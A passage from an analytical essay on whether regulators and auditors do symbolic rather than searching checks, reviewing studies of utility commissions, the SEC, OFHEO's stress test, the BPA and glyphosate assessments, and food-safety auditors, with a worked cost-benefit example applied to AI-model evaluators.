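Leaver tested the idea using the length of commissioners' terms. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should worry more about their reputation and open fewer reviews when costs fall. Capture theory, in which companies win regulators over with favours, predicts the opposite. Long terms give companies more time to build trust, so commissioners with long terms should open fewer reviews.

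The data cover 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In five states that changed the length of terms in this period, the average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%. Reviews became rarer everywhere, but in 24 states that kept long terms, the share fell only from 57% to 25%. The extra drop of about 26 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence on its own.

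Leaver's regressions, which adjusted for other differences between companies, commissions and states, showed a similar pattern. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the squawk model implies.

Each extra year of term was also associated with a reduction of about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour in residential prices, which Leaver put at about $20 a year for an average household. Leaver assumed that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. American homes of the period used about a third of that, so a saving of around $7 is more likely. The price result is still useful because the records often do not show whether the company or the commission asked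 for a review. If companies had asked for the extra reviews, prices should have gone up.

Leaver rejected the capture explanation with some confidence, but was more cautious about the squawk model. Commissioners with longer terms also have more time to learn the job, and experience could lead them to open more reviews. But in eleven states that shortened their terms, reviews dropped immediately by about 20 percentage points. Loss of experience would not explain this, since the commissioners in office had not yet lost any. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow individual commissioners, which Leaver left for later work. The results also cannot exclude a mixture of motives, in which companies are free to offer favours but find it cheaper to complain.

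This evidence also doesn't apply directly to the choice of a test, because Leaver's regulators decide whether to act on information they already have, while an evaluator decides how hard to look for it.

### A worked example

The following calculation applies the same ideas to the decision to look. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real evaluator. Assume that an evaluator cares only about its own standing, and compares a routine test with a searching one. Searching pays if

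h × d × (R + q × B − C) > V

where

- h is the chance that the model has a serious hidden risk;
- d is the added chance of finding it by searching;
- R is the credit for a finding;
- q is the chance that a miss comes to light and people trace it to the evaluator;
- B is the blame the evaluator then gets;
- C is the cost of a disputed finding, such as staff time, legal threats or a worse relationship with the developer;
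- V is the credit for a routine report.

The left side is small because the extra effort matters only if there is a risk to find and searching finds it. The evaluator then gains the credit and avoids the blame it would otherwise have expected, but has to deal with the dispute. With the routine report, the evaluator gets the credit every time.

Let h = 0.1, d = 0.5, R = 2 and V = 0.2. The table varies the other three quantities.

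| Chance of exposure (q) | Blame (B) | Cost of dispute (C) | Gain from searching | Choice that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | Routine |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 0.35 | Searching |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.10 | Routine |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 | Routine |

With B at 10 and C at 3, searching breaks even when a miss has a 50% chance of being exposed, so making misses easier to expose helps a lot. If C, the burden of a dispute, is 8 instead, searching breaks even only when exposure is certain, and greater openness cannot make it the better choice. Somebody would have to make findings less burdensome to report.

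The last row shows the effect of a recognised procedure. An evaluator that followed the accepted method can say that any competent tester would have missed the same risk. If people accept this, the blame falls from 10 to 4, and the routine test is again the better choice for the evaluator, though the public is no safer. The formula leaves out the possibility that a tester who tried something unusual and still missed the risk would get more blame than one who did the usual thing.

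It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose searching raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that have no serious hidden risk, and each counts as a loss of 3 for the evaluator. The gain in the second row then falls from 0.35 to about 0.22 (0.35 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 3), which is barely enough to justify searching.

Conscience makes staff more likely to choose the searching test. In the first row, if preventing harm is worth 5 to them, the gain from searching rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and they will search even though nobody is likely to catch them out if they don't. Conscience has much the same role here as the satisfaction of making the right decision has in Leaver's model, and there is no reason to think AI testers lack it.

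A routine test can also be the sensible choice. If serious risks are very rare in some type of model, or searching hardly improves the odds of finding one, an evaluator that cared only about public safety might spend its two weeks on something other than a search. The cases to worry about are those where searching would be worthwhile for the public but not for the evaluator.

### Conditions that favour symbolic work

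Symbolic work should be most likely under the conditions below, especially where several occur together. The suggested tests compare evaluators with similar funding and skill, because a shortage of either could produce the same pattern.

1. **Misses rarely come to light, or nobody can trace them.** If an outside group starts publishing its own tests of the same models, the evaluator should begin to search harder in the areas that group covers and not in others.
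2. **Findings are expensive to defend.** Evaluators that need a developer's goodwill to see its next model should report fewer disputed findings than evaluators with guaranteed access, when both test the same model.
3. **A recognised procedure excuses a miss.** After a testing standard comes out, evaluators should spend less time on tests outside it. Journalists and legislators should also be gentler about a miss if the evaluator followed the standard.
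4. **Routine reports earn credit whatever they contain.** Where funders count reports, much as a competition authority might count convictions, evaluators should produce more reports and fewer long investigations than where funders ask what changed as a result.
5. **Critics complain only about false alarms.** Evaluators with weaker methods should then hold back more than those with stronger ones, even when their evidence is equally good. The difference should shrink if somebody starts to publicise missed risks as well.
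6. **Testers will soon need a new job and depend on outsiders' opinion of them.** As the end of a contract approaches, the same person should become less willing to report a finding that a developer will dispute. Researchers would have to allow for experience, the factor that Leaver could not fully separate from length of term.

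## What does the record of financial regulators show?

Financial regulation is a good place to look for these patterns because it leaves records that outsiders can check. Agencies count the cases they bring, newspapers print their replies to critics, and occasionally a company that passed every official test collapses. Evidence that officials change what they do because of how others see them is not evidence that they miss serious risks, since officials who give no thought to their reputation can miss them too. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

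### A scandal at the Securities and Exchange Commission

In April 2010 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography at work. A member of Congress claimed that senior staff had spent more time on it than on preventing the financial crisis. The offenders were less than 1% of the workforce, and their conduct had no obvious effect on how well their offices investigated companies. The scandal was therefore close to an experiment, because it suddenly changed the agency's reputation but left its ability much the same.

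Two accounting professors, James Blann and Roger White, studied what happened next and summarised their findings in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026). They compared the six regional offices where offenders worked with the other five, quarter by quarter from 2008 to 2013, so anything that affected the whole agency, such as new legislation after the crisis, cannot explain a difference between the two groups. SEC leaders and Congress knew from the start of the scandal which offices were involved, but the public learned only in March 2011, after a judge ordered the agency to name them.

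The implicated offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies than expected in the quarter when the scandal broke, and did so again in the quarter after the judge's order. A typical office went from opening about two a quarter to about five. An earlier draft, Blann and White's *Caught with their pants down*, put the increase at about 90%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. According to the draft, a decrease was also plausible because embarrassed offices might have avoided doubtful cases, much as auditors, judges and central bankers become more cautious when their reputations are at stake.

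This is good evidence of a reputational motive. The offices must have been responding mainly to their own superiors and to Congress, because nobody outside government could see how many investigations an office had opened. Researchers obtained the figures years later through freedom of information requests. Some of the pressure may have come as direct orders, since headquarters also opened more investigations of its own in the implicated offices' regions but not elsewhere. Its investigations in those regions more than doubled both times, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

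It is harder to tell whether the offices found more wrongdoing. Each surge lasted about one quarter, which could mean that the offices were only trying to look busy. To check, Blann and White counted SEC enforcement releases in serious accounting and auditing cases. In the draft, these rose by about 7% in the implicated regions when the scandal broke, though this was not quite statistically significant. Investigations increased after the offices were named, and releases rose by about 13% in the quarter after that increase. Such cases usually take years, so the releases must have come from investigations that were already open. Staff may have worked harder on them or just finished them sooner, and according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, the data cannot fully separate real effort from strategic timing.

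The new investigations are ambiguous too. An office that opens more than twice its usual number within three months may be following up leads it had neglected, which would raise its detection rate. It may have hurried along preliminary inquiries that would have become investigations anyway, in which case only the dates changed. Or it may have lowered its standard for opening a case, which would also produce more false alarms. These are expensive for the companies concerned, whose shares typically fall by about 10% when an investigation becomes public.

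The result and the finding that American agencies became more rigid after threats to their reputation may both be right, although they seem to conflict. An office can bring many more cases of the usual kind without getting better at noticing an unusual one.

### When regulators reply and when they stay silent

The SEC offices responded where only insiders could see, but other researchers have studied public responses. In *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013) analysed how Israel's banking regulator, which is part of the central bank, reacted to published opinions about its work between 1998 and mid-2009. As in the pattern already described, it stayed silent where its reputation was secure and replied where its reputation was weaker. It also tended to stay silent on matters outside its field.

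A second study, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015), examined what the regulator said when it did answer, from 1996 to 2012. It found that the regulator tended to deny claims that its rules were excessive. When critics called it too lenient, it was more likely to admit that a problem existed, but it mostly blamed others. Accusing a regulator of leniency is close to accusing it of missing a risk. Research on blame avoidance would predict that a regulator accused in this way admits the problem but shifts the responsibility, though it may also be right that somebody else was at fault.

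In *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, Bach, Jugl and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for BaFin, which supervises banks, insurers and securities markets in Germany. They collected 4,312 articles that mentioned BaFin in a leading newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, between 2002 and 2016. Of these, 710 contained an opinion about BaFin, and 101 of those (14%) also carried a response from it.

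The odds that BaFin responded were about six times as high when the opinion was negative as when it was positive. They were 1.9 times as high if the article dealt with BaFin's performance, and 2.4 times as high if it dealt with whether BaFin had followed the rules. Opinion on both subjects was mostly unfavourable. Comments on the agency's expertise, where praise and criticism were nearly balanced, made no detectable difference. Like the Israeli regulator, BaFin defended itself mainly on subjects where its reputation was weak.

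Opinions from current and former employees raised the odds of a response from BaFin about 13-fold, more than opinions from any other source. This does not fit the behaviour of a purely defensive agency. After reading the articles, Bach and colleagues concluded that BaFin answered its employees because it tended to agree with them.

The study measured the strength of each part of BaFin's reputation from the same articles it used to count the agency's responses. This weakness matters because the theory is often accused of explaining things after the fact. Bach and colleagues suggest that future studies also use interviews or surveys, which would give an independent measure. They also had to assume that BaFin had chosen to stay silent whenever an article carried no response, although the journalist may not have asked, or the agency may have answered a few days later.

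Together, the three studies make a fair case that reputation influences what financial regulators say in public. They did not measure how many problems the regulators found, and an agency that ignores its critics may still inspect banks thoroughly.

### How the SEC's enforcement totals grew

Regulators also publish figures about their own work. Each autumn the SEC announces how many enforcement actions it brought in the past fiscal year. The total for fiscal 2014 was 755, a record at the time. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) examined 9,679 actions from fiscal years 2000 to 2014 to find out what the totals contained.

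An enforcement action is a legal proceeding, and one piece of misconduct can lead to several. In 2013 the SEC sued an Atlanta attorney for defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then brought one proceeding to bar the attorney from the securities industry and another to stop the attorney practising before the SEC. All three counted towards that year's total of enforcement actions. In another case, an investigation of one promoter's twenty mining companies produced twenty actions.

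Velikonja called the later proceedings "follow-on" actions. Over the period, their share of the total rose from 23% to 34%. The full count grew by 50%, from 503 in 2000 to 755 in 2014. Without follow-on actions and other duplicates, it grew by 31%, from 388 to 507, and peaked in 2009 rather than 2014.

Easy cases accounted for much of the remaining growth. When a company fails to file its financial reports on time, the SEC does not have to prove intent, and the company often does not contest the case. According to The Intercept (2015), which drew on Velikonja's data, such cases rose from 10 in 2005 to more than 100 a year, and involved 35% of all defendants in 2013. When Velikonja also excluded these cases, and proceedings against people who had disobeyed earlier orders, enforcement was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014.

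The SEC had a reason to prefer large totals. Its leaders cited them to Congress when asking for more money. Under federal law, if an agency misses a performance target three years in a row, the White House budget office may propose ending the programme or cutting its budget. The agency largely chooses its own performance measures.

Even so, Velikonja found no evidence that officials split cases to raise the count. Often some defendants had settled while others were still contesting their cases, and in the mining case the law seemed to require separate proceedings. A change in 2014 is more suspicious. Follow-on actions that did not stem from an earlier SEC case jumped from 23 to 81 in a year, mostly against people already convicted of crimes. Velikonja thought the best explanation was that managers had told staff to search criminal records for people to bar. Barring convicted fraudsters protects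 investors, but the sudden interest in old convictions suggests that the office was looking for results it could count.

The SEC defended itself by saying that it had been open about how it compiled the figures (Lynch, 2015). That is partly fair. Velikonja could count the actions again only because the SEC had listed them, and judged the SEC's reporting more transparent than that of other agencies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, for example, reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations, but its calculation excluded every case it had not referred to them.

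Outside scrutiny appears to have quickly improved the SEC's reporting. About a month after Velikonja circulated the study, the SEC began to report follow-on actions separately. By fiscal 2019, it was also reporting late-filing cases separately, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity*.

Better categories do not show how much wrongdoing the SEC detects. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 92 actions in the first half of fiscal 2026, compared with an average of 225 for fiscal years 2018 to 2025. Late filings, which inflate the count, made up only 4% of the 92, but there were also far fewer actions of other kinds. Brattle connected the slowdown with Paul Atkins's arrival as chair in April 2025. The count does not show whether companies' conduct improved, worsened or stayed the same.

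The totals show that a regulator can appear to be doing more while its main work stays level. The agency had an incentive to protect its standing and budget, and the totals fit that incentive, but they are weaker evidence of motive than the response to the 2010 scandal. They don't show whether the agency got better or worse at detecting fraud, because nobody knows how many frauds there were to find.

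### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

In mortgage finance, events eventually revealed what a regulator had missed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are private companies that Congress created to support home lending. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had to check every quarter that they had enough capital to absorb losses in a severe downturn. It used a stress test, a calculation of how a firm would fare under bad conditions.

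OFHEO took almost a decade to develop the test, which came into force in 2002. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe how it worked:

1. From loans made between 1979 and 1997, OFHEO estimated how the chance of default depended on such things as the age of the loan and its size relative to the value of the house.
2. It adjusted these estimates to reflect a bad historical episode, the losses on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma.
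3. It applied the results to the companies' current mortgages over an imaginary ten years, once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones. House prices followed the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993.
4. It required enough capital to survive the worse of the two runs, plus 30% for management and operational risks.

Experts called the test "state of the art". Prominent economists, writing in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, usually by a wide margin. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

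#### What the test missed

OFHEO never updated its estimates, although lending changed greatly in those years. In the older data, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was about 16 times as likely to default. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted.

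Frame and colleagues estimated the losses that better models would have predicted. They used commercial data on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and kept OFHEO's assumptions about house prices and interest rates. The table compares the estimated losses, as a share of outstanding loans, with the 0.45% minimum capital that the law required for mortgage guarantees.

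| Version of the model | When estimated losses passed 0.45% | Estimated losses at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| With estimates updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

The published model produced its first warning in the same quarter as the rescue. Routine updating would have given the regulator about nine months' notice.

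OFHEO's scenario also assumed too mild a path for house prices. They fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with about 18% in the real downturn. Frame and colleagues do not blame the regulator much for this, since the data contained no precedent for the real fall and most of the market failed to foresee it. They are more critical of the scenario's first ten quarters, in which prices rose by 2%. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so new loans faced no fall in prices when they were most vulnerable. Using the actual fall in prices and the best of the three models would have revealed the companies' lack of capital by late 2006. That calculation relies on hindsight, but the regulator could have updated its estimates without it.

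The test also covered only mortgages that the companies already held, and assumed they would take on no new business for ten years. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Even under the improved models, the companies could therefore have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, a result that Frame and colleagues did not find plausible. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out new business because any assumptions about it would be speculative, so OFHEO could cite expert advice to defend one of the test's biggest gaps.

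#### Why OFHEO did not update it

Frame and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the law, which required the test to be public and specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat it, and required formal consultation on changes. OFHEO published every equation and estimate, so any serious revision meant a slow administrative process. The companies also knew exactly what the test measured and could take risks that it did not capture. The researchers think this turned the test into a "compliance exercise". However, publication also allowed them to rebuild the test years later and show where it had gone wrong.

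Frame and colleagues also offer a political explanation, inferring that OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that might hurt Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget authorisation for 2005 required its director to be replaced before it could receive its money.

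That inference is reasonable, but it rests on the agency's circumstances, not on records of its officials' thinking. It also suggests that the agency feared powerful companies and their allies, which is closer to capture than to concern for reputation. OFHEO was not always timid. It pursued the accounting investigation and in 2005 forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, which then showed that the company had fallen short of its minimum capital in 2002 and 2003. The case is the clearest example of poor detection in this record, but it does not establish a reputational motive.

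If OFHEO had found the problem earlier, it would have had to make the companies raise a great deal of capital quickly, charge more or support fewer loans. Frame and colleagues accept that this could have made the financial crisis worse. A regulator that expects a finding to cause such harm has a reason to be content with the old model, even if nobody is lobbying it.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the argument about process

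Supervisors sometimes find problems and then fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The following month, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it correct the weaknesses they did identify.

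Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a critical conclusion. Such pressure makes it harder to report a finding, even for people who do not care about their reputation. The review is good evidence of poor detection and slow action, but weak evidence of a reputational motive. The Federal Reserve was also examining its own conduct, so it had a reputation to protect when deciding how to explain the failure.

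In late 2025, under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' processes, procedures and documentation. The change is understandable, because an examiner who fills a report with criticism of committee minutes can defend the report but may have paid too little attention to a bond portfolio that is losing value.

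The objection to narrower supervision is that examiners can often see weak processes before any losses appear. A bank that does not properly measure its exposure to interest rates may look profitable for years. If examiners have to show that a weakness is already financially material before they press the bank about it, they may do less symbolic work but also catch fewer problems while these are still cheap to fix.

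The number of criticisms that examiners issue cannot settle the argument, because it would fall whether they stopped recording trivial faults or stopped noticing early signs of trouble. A better test would be to check how many of the banks that later got into difficulty under each policy had been warned about the risk that caused it, and how long beforehand.

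## What does the record of food-safety regulators and auditors show?

Food regulators' mistakes are usually harder to see than those of bank supervisors, which can end in a bank's collapse. A chemical that slightly raises the risk of disease across a population leaves no single event to investigate. Researchers can instead compare agencies that assessed the same chemical at about the same time. If the agencies had similar skills and evidence but still disagreed, there must be another reason, and concern for reputation may be one.

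### Two conclusions about bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, and tiny amounts pass into food. In September 2011 the French food and environmental health agency, ANSES, warned that BPA could affect health even at low doses. In January 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises EU institutions and member states, concluded that BPA "poses no health risk to consumers of any age group" at the levels people were then taking in. France had by then suspended BPA in all food packaging, and the Czech Republic, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had complained that the French law put up unjustified barriers between member states.

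Rimkutė attributed the difference to the agencies' audiences in *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2018). In France these audiences mostly wanted the same thing. Sixteen campaign groups petitioned for a total ban, many consumers feared chemicals that disrupt hormones, and the health ministry asked ANSES for several reports. When the National Assembly voted on a ban in October 2011, only two of the 350 members taking part opposed it. Rimkutė argued that the main danger to ANSES's reputation was appearing insensitive to these fears, so the agency acted as a guardian of public health and recommended precaution.

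EFSA's audiences disagreed. Campaigners accused its experts of being too close to industry, while plastics manufacturers accused ANSES of stretching the data. Some member states wanted tighter rules and others did not, and the European Commission said it would wait for EFSA's conclusions. None of them was strong enough to dictate an answer, but the dispute threatened EFSA's scientific reputation. According to Rimkutė, EFSA defended it by being as rigorous as it could. It extended its deadlines several times and spent almost three years on the assessment.

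Rimkutė drew on official documents, the trade press, 13 interviews and a public meeting that EFSA held in Brussels in April 2014. The interviewees were six academic experts, three people from industry, one from a campaign group and only three who worked for national or EU agencies. These sources are a reasonable basis for describing the pressures on each agency, but a weak one for explaining why the scientists advising ANSES chose their methods.

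The argument about ANSES depended on the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard assessment establishes whether a substance can cause harm. A risk assessment also estimates how much harm different doses do and how much of the substance people take in. Bleach is hazardous, but a sealed bottle on a high shelf poses little risk. Rimkutė wrote that ANSES had assessed only the hazard, not the likelihood of harm. In Rimkutė's account, this approach drew attention to the scientific uncertainties and so allowed the agency to recommend a ban.

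### ANSES's reply

Roger Genet, the head of ANSES, objected to the study in the journal that had published it (Genet, 2019, *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, ‘Organizational reputation and risk regulation’*). He denied that ANSES had started from a protectionist position. He said that ANSES had chosen independent experts through an open call and that they had reviewed the literature by standard methods. He also complained that Rimkutė had relied on a 2011 press file and overlooked a risk assessment that ANSES published in 2013.

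The complaint about sources is correct, since the press file is the only document by ANSES alone in Rimkutė's reference list. However, Rimkutė's description fits what ANSES had done by 2011. In November of that year, after the Commission asked them to explain their differences, EFSA and ANSES (2011) agreed that ANSES had completed only hazard identification, the first of four steps in a risk assessment. ANSES planned to finish the other three in 2012.

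Rimkutė was wrong to say that ANSES had not assessed the likelihood of harm from bisphenol A (BPA). ANSES published an assessment in April 2013, five years before Rimkutė's article. It covered exposure through food, air and skin, according to ANSES's *Bisphenol A*. Food accounted for more than 80% of people's exposure, and about half of the dietary exposure came from canned products. ANSES found a potential risk to the unborn children of exposed women, because BPA might change the structure of the mammary gland in a way that could promote tumours later. Its experts had "moderate" confidence in this finding. They estimated that 20–25% of pregnant women were exposed to more BPA than ANSES advised, according to Food Packaging Forum's *BPA exposure is harmful* (2013).

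The agencies had also used different rules for choosing evidence. For its 2011 report, ANSES excluded no study in advance, and it gave studies of animals injected with BPA the same weight as studies of animals fed it. EFSA relied mainly on feeding studies that tested several doses, because animals process BPA differently when they swallow it. Compared with EFSA's rule, ANSES's makes a missed risk less likely but a false alarm more likely. A scientist could honestly prefer either, particularly since ANSES was studying all routes of exposure and EFSA only food.

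ANSES continued to argue on technical grounds. When EFSA published a draft of its new assessment, ANSES responded with the 57-page *Opinion of the French Agency for Food, Environmental and Occupational Health & Safety* (2014). It objected that EFSA had divided the evidence so finely that related effects looked isolated, and that EFSA had not explained what made a body of evidence more or less reliable. It also defended some experiments that EFSA had discounted, but conceded that EFSA was right to question what some effects on the ovaries meant for fertility.

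The scientific disagreement was narrower than the public conclusions suggest. DTU, a Danish technical university that reviewed EFSA's 2015 safety limit for BPA, noted that EFSA had rated effects on mammary gland development as "likely". But EFSA thought that people took in too little BPA to cause concern.

### How much of the explanation survives

Rimkutė's description of the two sets of audiences is well supported, as is the claim that scrutiny made EFSA more careful. One academic expert recalled that "we knew what we were writing would be read very carefully". Consistent with this, a later study by Rimkutė (2019), *Building organizational reputation in the European regulatory state*, analysed the communications of all 45 EU agencies and found that those under greater reputational threat emphasised their technical work more.

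The claim that ANSES fitted its science to its audience is much weaker. The health ministry's original request, made in June 2009, covered a whole class of chemicals in consumer products, so the inquiry was not simply a response to the campaign against BPA. Rimkutė also acknowledged not testing other explanations, such as regulatory capture or differences in how well the agencies were insulated from politicians.

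The timing of the French law does favour the reputational account, though neither Rimkutė nor Genet discussed it. Parliament adopted the law in December 2012, about four months before ANSES published its full risk assessment. ANSES's warning had already helped to bring about a ban, so announcing that the risk was negligible would have been very awkward. That gives ANSES a possible motive, but there is no evidence that this motive influenced the experts.

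Researchers could learn more from the other chemicals covered by the 2009 request, most of which had no national campaign against them. If ANSES applied the same rules of evidence to those chemicals as to BPA, public pressure over BPA would be a poor explanation for its methods. If it required noticeably stronger proof for chemicals that drew little public attention, Rimkutė's account would be much more convincing.

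Even if Rimkutė is right about ANSES, the case differs from most that worry critics of regulators. ANSES's most powerful audiences wanted it to find a danger, so concern for its reputation would have made it more likely to raise an alarm. An agency that wants to please its audience will avoid unwelcome findings, which in some places include a finding that a product is safe.

### EFSA's later change of mind

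In April 2023 EFSA reversed its conclusion, announcing in *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* that BPA in the diet was a health concern for consumers of all ages. It cut the safe daily intake per kilogram of body weight from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times lower. People with average or high exposure exceeded the new limit. From 20 January 2025 the EU banned BPA in materials that touch food (European Commission, *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A*, 2025). The main transition period ended on 20 July 2026 (EU Agri-Food Platform, *EU ban on bisphenol A in food contact materials*, 2026).

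ANSES may have reached the better policy for reasons that had little to do with the evidence EFSA later found persuasive. EFSA's experts reviewed more than 800 studies published since January 2013 and based the new limit on a different effect, an increase in certain immune cells in the spleens of mice. The key experiment came out in 2016, after both agencies had finished the assessments in dispute.

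The reversal fits less well with the description of EFSA as the rigorous agency. In 2015 EFSA called its safety limit temporary because the evidence had gaps, but it also told the public that BPA posed no health risk at current levels. A reader of that statement could reasonably have thought the matter more settled than EFSA's own experts did. Nothing suggests that EFSA did poor work or meant to mislead anyone, but even a careful assessment can be published under a headline that overstates its certainty.

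The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has to consider BPA in medicine packaging, rejected the new limit. EMA (2023) did not dispute that the immune cells had increased in mice, but wanted direct evidence that the increase led to disease. EFSA thought the evidence as a whole made a link sufficiently likely. The two agencies agreed that they could not resolve the difference, because they had different purposes and different definitions of a harmful effect. Those differences are enough to explain the disagreement without a theory of reputation.

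The 2015 assessment missed a risk if judged by EFSA's present standard, while the 2023 assessment may have raised a false alarm if judged by EMA's. Outsiders still cannot say with confidence which agency was better at detecting the danger, even after more than a decade of work on one of the most thoroughly tested chemicals.

### Silence and effort in the glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, set off a similar dispute. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed. Critics accused the regulators of bad science, and the accusations grew worse after lawsuit documents showed that Monsanto had ghostwritten studies supporting the product's safety.

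Rimkutė (2020), in *Strategic silence or regulatory talk*, compared how the agencies defended themselves. The EU agencies, which were still establishing their reputations, issued four public responses. EFSA's director called some of the accusations part of "an orchestrated campaign". EFSA also published about 6,000 pages of background documents and released raw data, rejecting most of the companies' requests for confidentiality. The EPA, whose role was older and better known, did not answer the specific accusations.

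This fits the pattern among Israeli and German financial regulators, which tended to stay silent where their reputations were secure. But it compares only one well-established agency with two newer ones, and they differ in many other ways. The Commission had asked the EU agencies to answer one of their critics, so at least one of the four responses was not entirely their own choice. The EPA also did speak publicly about glyphosate in August 2019, when it attacked California's requirement for a cancer warning on glyphosate products as inaccurate.

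EPA officials told Rimkutė that they had reviewed the studies more comprehensively than usual and given outside experts and the public extra opportunities to comment. If that is accurate, public silence coincided with more work. The officials were defending their own assessment, but the EPA also published its supporting documents, so outsiders can check at least part of the claim.

The study did not establish whether any of the agencies had missed a risk. Christopher Portier, a scientist, reanalysed the data EFSA had released and reported eight significant increases in tumours that the European assessments had left out. The agencies replied that none of his findings changed the assessment. An outsider would have to examine the animal experiments to settle that question.

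### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Private auditors do many of the checks on American food. Retailers and manufacturers often require a supplier to pass an audit before buying from it, and the supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor. Two fatal outbreaks made the weakness of this arrangement widely known.

A private auditor rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant "superior" not long before investigators traced a deadly salmonella outbreak to it. Nestlé had earlier sent its own auditors to the peanut company's plants and declined to buy from it. The visits took place at different times, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that an auditor working for the buyer could find problems that one working for the supplier did not. A jury later convicted the Peanut Corporation's head of knowingly selling contaminated products, and even a well-motivated auditor might have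 struggled with managers who were prepared to deceive people.

Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, also received a "superior" rating shortly before its melons, contaminated with listeria, caused one of the deadliest outbreaks of food-borne illness in American history. The farm had started washing its melons in water without disinfectant. The auditor recorded this, but could defend the rating because the scoring rules did not make it a reason to fail the farm.

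Timothy Lytton, an American law professor, traces such failures to the incentives of everyone involved. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014), which he wrote with Lesley McAllister, examines the conflict of interest that arises when the audited company pays the auditor. A supplier wants a cheap, quick audit and a high score, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the next contract. The buyer could insist on a thorough audit, but that costs more and may disqualify a supplier the buyer would like to keep. If the buyer mainly wants a certificate on file, nobody in the transaction has much reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

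This is a commercial version of symbolic assurance, and it depends less on public reputation than the cases of government agencies do. An auditing firm has a reputation to protect with suppliers as well as buyers, and suppliers may value it for being easy to deal with. Capture is a simpler explanation than reputation. Randomly assigning auditors to suppliers would weaken the incentive to be lenient, because suppliers could no longer reward lenient auditors with more work.

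The two outbreaks do not show how often private auditors miss serious problems. They became famous because people died, but nobody investigates the many highly rated plants that cause no outbreak, and some of those may be just as dirty. Estimating a detection rate would require choosing plants at random, sending in a second team soon after the ordinary audit, and comparing the two teams' findings.

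### Tired inspectors and the previous visit

Inspectors can also miss problems for reasons unrelated to reputation or payment. Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020) to see whether inspectors' schedules affected how many violations they recorded.

Inspectors recorded fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also recorded fewer when a visit was likely to keep them at work past their usual finishing time. Kitchens have no obvious reason to be cleaner at those times, so the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked violations or chose not to record them.

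Inspectors also recorded more violations at a business when the one they had visited just before had many. If that earlier business had deteriorated since its last inspection, it influenced the next visit more than if it had improved. Ibáñez and Toffel connected this difference with negativity bias, which Weaver used to explain why politicians avoid blame. Here, though, the bias made inspectors more vigilant.

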